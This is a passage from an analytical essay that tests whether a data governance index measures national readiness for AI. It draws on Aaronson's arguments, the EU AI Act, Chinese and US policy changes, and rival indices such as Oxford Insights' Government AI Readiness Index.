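The link between consultation and trust remains largely untested. Aaronson and Moreno cite OECD surveys in which only 32% of people thought their government would likely adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and only 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government. These figures fit the argument, but they do not show that replying to comments raises trust. The project's data cannot show this either, because four responsive governments are too few to compare meaningfully with the other 65.

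## From data governance to readiness for AI

In her November 2024 essay *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson argues that governments have neglected one of their main tools for making AI safe and trustworthy, the rules on data. Her argument has four steps:

1. Developers build AI from personal, public and proprietary data, much of which comes from other countries.
2. Most governments protect some types of data but are only starting to build the institutions to enforce the rules, and few binding international rules exist.
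3. Without shared rules, developers will find it harder to assemble accurate, complete and representative datasets.
4. AI systems built on poor datasets will go on making mistakes, and people may stop trusting them.

Aaronson warns that users and investors might then turn to other ways of analysing data, and the world would lose some of the benefit. The Hub's scores support her claim that governments' rules are incomplete. The scores do not cover the quality of AI datasets or public trust, so the rest of her argument needs other evidence.

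### Why data for AI are hard to govern

Aaronson's main example is the large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on two pools of data. The first is data that developers have collected, bought or generated by computer, and that they treat as proprietary. The second comes from web scraping, the automated copying of huge numbers of web pages. A scrape captures only a sample of the web at one moment, and it is hard to tell how well that sample represents the world. The sample may also contain personal details and copyrighted work whose owners never directly agreed to this use.

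Data suppliers, developers and the people the data describe often live in different countries, so no single government can oversee the whole process. Companies also reveal little about what they collect. Only about 20 firms, in a few rich countries, have the computing power, money and data to build large language models. Aaronson doubts that these firms will make their datasets represent the rest of the world without an incentive.

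Governments make data scarcer too. Australia, Canada, China, the UK and the US now see large pools of data as a security risk, and Aaronson expects restrictions on access to make AI datasets less complete. This complicates her argument, because such restrictions are themselves data governance. A privacy law also makes datasets less complete if it lets people keep their records out of them. Japan and Singapore, by contrast, allowed developers to scrape copyrighted articles, which should make datasets more complete at the authors' expense. Whether better-governed data produce better datasets therefore depends on what the rules require or allow, which a count of rules doesn't show.

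Poor data are also only one cause of AI mistakes. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson attributes chatbots' false statements to either problematic datasets or incorrect assumptions made by the model. Rules on data would help mainly with the datasets. The last step in the argument, from mistakes to lost trust, is a prediction, and the essay offers no evidence that users have abandoned AI because of inaccurate answers.

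### Do AI laws ignore data?

Aaronson says that most efforts to govern AI, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, "say relatively little about data". The order mentioned data 76 times but, in her reading, contained little about how to govern them beyond protecting personal data and intellectual property.

Her claim is too strong for the AI Act. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. These are almost exactly the qualities Aaronson asks for. Providers must also consider where the data came from and examine the datasets for bias. Aaronson herself mentions in her essay that the EU will require more information about the origin of data in high-risk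 systems.

Aaronson's argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which include the large language models that most concern her. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act sets no equivalent standard of accuracy or representativeness for that content.

International agreements come closer to her description. In 2017, 71 countries began talks on digital trade at the World Trade Organization, and about 90 members had joined by 2024. The text they settled on that July covers personal data but has no binding language on the free flow of data and does not mention AI. The United States had promoted rules on data flows since 1997, but it withdrew its support for some of them in November 2023, saying it needed room to regulate its own large technology companies. The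 Hub's metric would not register this change because it records the agreements a country has joined rather than its position in negotiations.

Aaronson credits China with doing more than any other country to link data governance to the governance of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Chinese rules require providers of AI services to:

- use data and models from lawful sources
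- respect other people's intellectual property
- obtain personal data with consent or on another legal basis
- take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

A one-party state can also use a requirement for truthful data as a tool of censorship. Ambitious policies do not guarantee results, either. The GovLab, a research group that works on data and governance, described an online discussion in January 2026 in which Aaronson called China's official data markets "shockingly unsuccessful so far" because few companies had joined. She also found it interesting that the government had asked for public comment on its draft rules for chatbots.

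China ranked 21st of 52 in the Hub's first round, two years before it issued its rules for generative AI. Those rules would add little to its score today because the metric has no indicator for training data. They could help China qualify for the "responsible AI initiatives" mark, but many countries can earn that mark without regulating training data.

### What the scores say about AI

Four of the 26 indicators explicitly concern AI or automated decisions. The table shows how many points each was worth on the 2021 list and on the later list that the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub supplied to the Gothenburg catalogue.

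| Indicator | Points in 2021 | Points on the later list |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Protection from automated decisions | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| AI ethics framework, later responsible AI initiatives | 4.17 | 3.33 |
| OECD AI Principles | 4.17 | 3.33 |
| Total | 15.83 | 14.17 |

A government could fail all four AI items and still score 85.83. The weight of these items fell slightly in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the researchers added indicators to the responsible and international attributes. They did not intend to play down AI.

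The four items are also quite undemanding. A government can publish an AI strategy mainly to help its companies grow, and the OECD AI Principles are not binding. Protection from automated decisions is the only one of the four that must be in binding law. It concerns how an organisation uses a system on people, for example to reject a loan application without human review, rather than how a developer built the system.

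In the fourth round, only 29 of the 69 governments (42%) had adopted responsible AI initiatives. Aaronson reported that six of them did so in 2023, which implies that about a third of the sample had such initiatives a year earlier. That is quick growth for one year, but 71% of the smaller 2021 sample already had an AI strategy, so governments have been readier to plan for AI than to adopt measures meant to keep it ethical.

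### The US order and the AI Safety Institute

In its June 2024 announcement, George Washington University wrote that "the U.S. shines" in responsible AI, citing Biden's executive order and the new US AI Safety Institute as examples. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

The order lasted another seven months. According to the OECD, the Trump administration revoked it on 20 January 2025, its first day in office.

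The institute survived, but with a different name and purpose. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A statement listed on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a change in official vocabulary that Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

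The centre still evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capabilities, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which also relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's draft guidance until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means how much an AI system increases what its users can do, including dangerous things.

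Trump also issued his own executive order on 2 June 2026, directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with AI developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order calls for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

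If researchers scored the United States again, they might remove the mark on a strict reading of "responsible AI initiatives", because the order is gone and the centre has dropped "safety" from its name. On a looser reading they would keep it, since officials still test models for dangerous abilities. The choice would change the country's total by only 3.33 points.

The case also shows how quickly a yearly score can go out of date. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Regular rounds would record such reversals, but the fourth came out before this order was revoked, so the 2024 announcement still praises the United States for it.

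### The 2025 consultation

In March 2025, the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub announced that it would "revamp" its indicators because of AI's growing importance to economic growth and national security. It wanted to know which aspects of data governance help developers create, test and deploy AI. It asked the public to name missing strategies, policies, institutions or agreements, and to identify indicators that were unclear, outdated or less relevant.

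A metric revised along these lines might reward different things. The existing indicators mostly concern what a government owes its citizens, such as access to documents, protection of their personal data and a say in policy. AI developers may instead want permission to scrape copyrighted articles, which writers may regard as a failure to protect their work. The Hub would have to decide whether Japan deserves a point for its policy. Testing also raises questions that the existing indicators barely cover, such as whether outside experts can examine a model's training data.

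No revised edition or separate score for AI readiness seems to have followed. In January 2026, the website menu of the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub still listed the consultation among the Hub's research but did not list a fifth round, so the 2024 scores appear to be the latest.

Aaronson has become more concerned with enforcement. At the January 2026 discussion, she said that the public did not yet recognise the importance of data, and that even countries with data protection laws had gaps in enforcement, for example on web scraping. She had also compared AI companies' promises with how their chatbots behaved over time on matters such as self-harm, data protection and freedom of expression. Some chatbots had improved, but others had gaps or had got worse. She thought outside evaluators could do little about this without access to training data, which companies might not provide unless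 governments require it.

If she is right, the existing scores miss much of what matters for AI, because they do not measure enforcement.

### Does a high score mean a country is ready?

Whether a country is ready for AI depends on what it is supposed to be ready for. Aaronson is mainly concerned with governing the data in AI systems, while other researchers ask whether a country can benefit from AI or manage its dangers. The United States, for example, does badly on the Hub's metric but very well on at least one measure of AI readiness.

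That measure is the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) use 69 indicators to assess how far the governments of 195 countries can "harness AI to benefit the public". Earlier editions measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The indicators cover policy, governance, infrastructure, use in the public sector, the spread of AI through the economy, and society's resilience to the resulting changes. The United States ranks first because of its companies, research institutions and computing power. Canada ranks 12th; in the Hub's 2024 round it was tenth, well ahead of the United States.

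These rankings are compatible because the United States has a strong AI industry but incomplete rules on data, and each index gives more weight to one of these facts. The Hub's researchers had seen this gap themselves, and in 2022 George Washington University described the country as an example of "divergence between digital prowess and data governance". But AI companies have clearly flourished there without a comprehensive federal privacy law, which weakens the claim in the university's 2024 announcement that the top countries' laws and institutions had created a stable environment in which AI and similar sectors can flourish.

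China rose from 23rd to eighth in the Oxford Insights index in one year. Some of the rise may come from the index's new research question and method, much as the Hub's new list of indicators in 2022 could change a country's score. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher still, because outsiders have limited information about its government projects and its use of AI. A similar lack of information weakens the Hub's scores.

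Under infrastructure, the Oxford Insights index also assesses whether a country has enough high-quality data for AI, and whether the data are accessible and can move securely within the country and across its borders. Aaronson's argument requires this kind of assessment, which the Hub's metric lacks. Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Report* (2025) similarly covers the availability of data and countries' ability to use them, as well as governance. The Hub's researchers check only that a government has an open data portal, not whether the files on it are current or usable.

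The AGILE Index 2025, from a team led by the Beijing-based AI researcher Yi Zeng, deals more directly with AI governance. It assesses 40 countries on how developed their AI is, the conditions for governing it, the instruments they use and how effective their governance is. The OECD surveys central governments on how well prepared they are to use AI, including their oversight bodies and their openness about algorithms. The United States and Germany did not take part in 2025, so the OECD has no data on either. The Hub gathers its own evidence, so it can score governments that do not answer questionnaires.

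Researchers could test Aaronson's inference more directly by combining the Hub's scores with one of these indices. They would need to compare countries with similar incomes, since wealth probably raises scores on both. Even a close match would not show that data rules caused readiness, because capable governments may be good at both.

A high score does not mean that a country has an AI law. Aaronson wrote in 2024 that only China and the EU had approved comprehensive AI regulation, so five of that year's top ten (the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil and Canada) had none. They may have had other ways of governing AI, but the UK's first place is not evidence that it had written more rules for AI than the countries below it.

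Aaronson and colleagues also excluded intellectual property and competition policy from the 2021 list, although her essay treats the scraping of copyrighted work and the concentration of AI in about 20 firms as two of the main problems. A government could therefore settle the copyright dispute or break up a data monopoly without raising its score on the metric.

The indicators also don't cover whether regulators employ people who understand how models work, whether officials test models themselves, or whether the law gives them any power over the developers of the most advanced systems. The United States has some of this capacity to oversee AI companies. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute. A country with such a testing centre may get no more credit than one that has published ethical principles,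 since both would probably fall under the "responsible AI initiatives" indicator.

These gaps matter more for what Oxford Insights calls "model makers", the few countries able to build the most advanced AI, than for "model takers", which manage the effects of AI made elsewhere. Oxford Insights expects the divide between the two to become clearer. The metric leaves out much of what a model maker needs, especially the power to inspect a system before its release, so it fits model takers better. Kenya, for example, has little control over how a foreign company trains a chatbot, but it can give its citizens rights over their data and a regulator to complain to.
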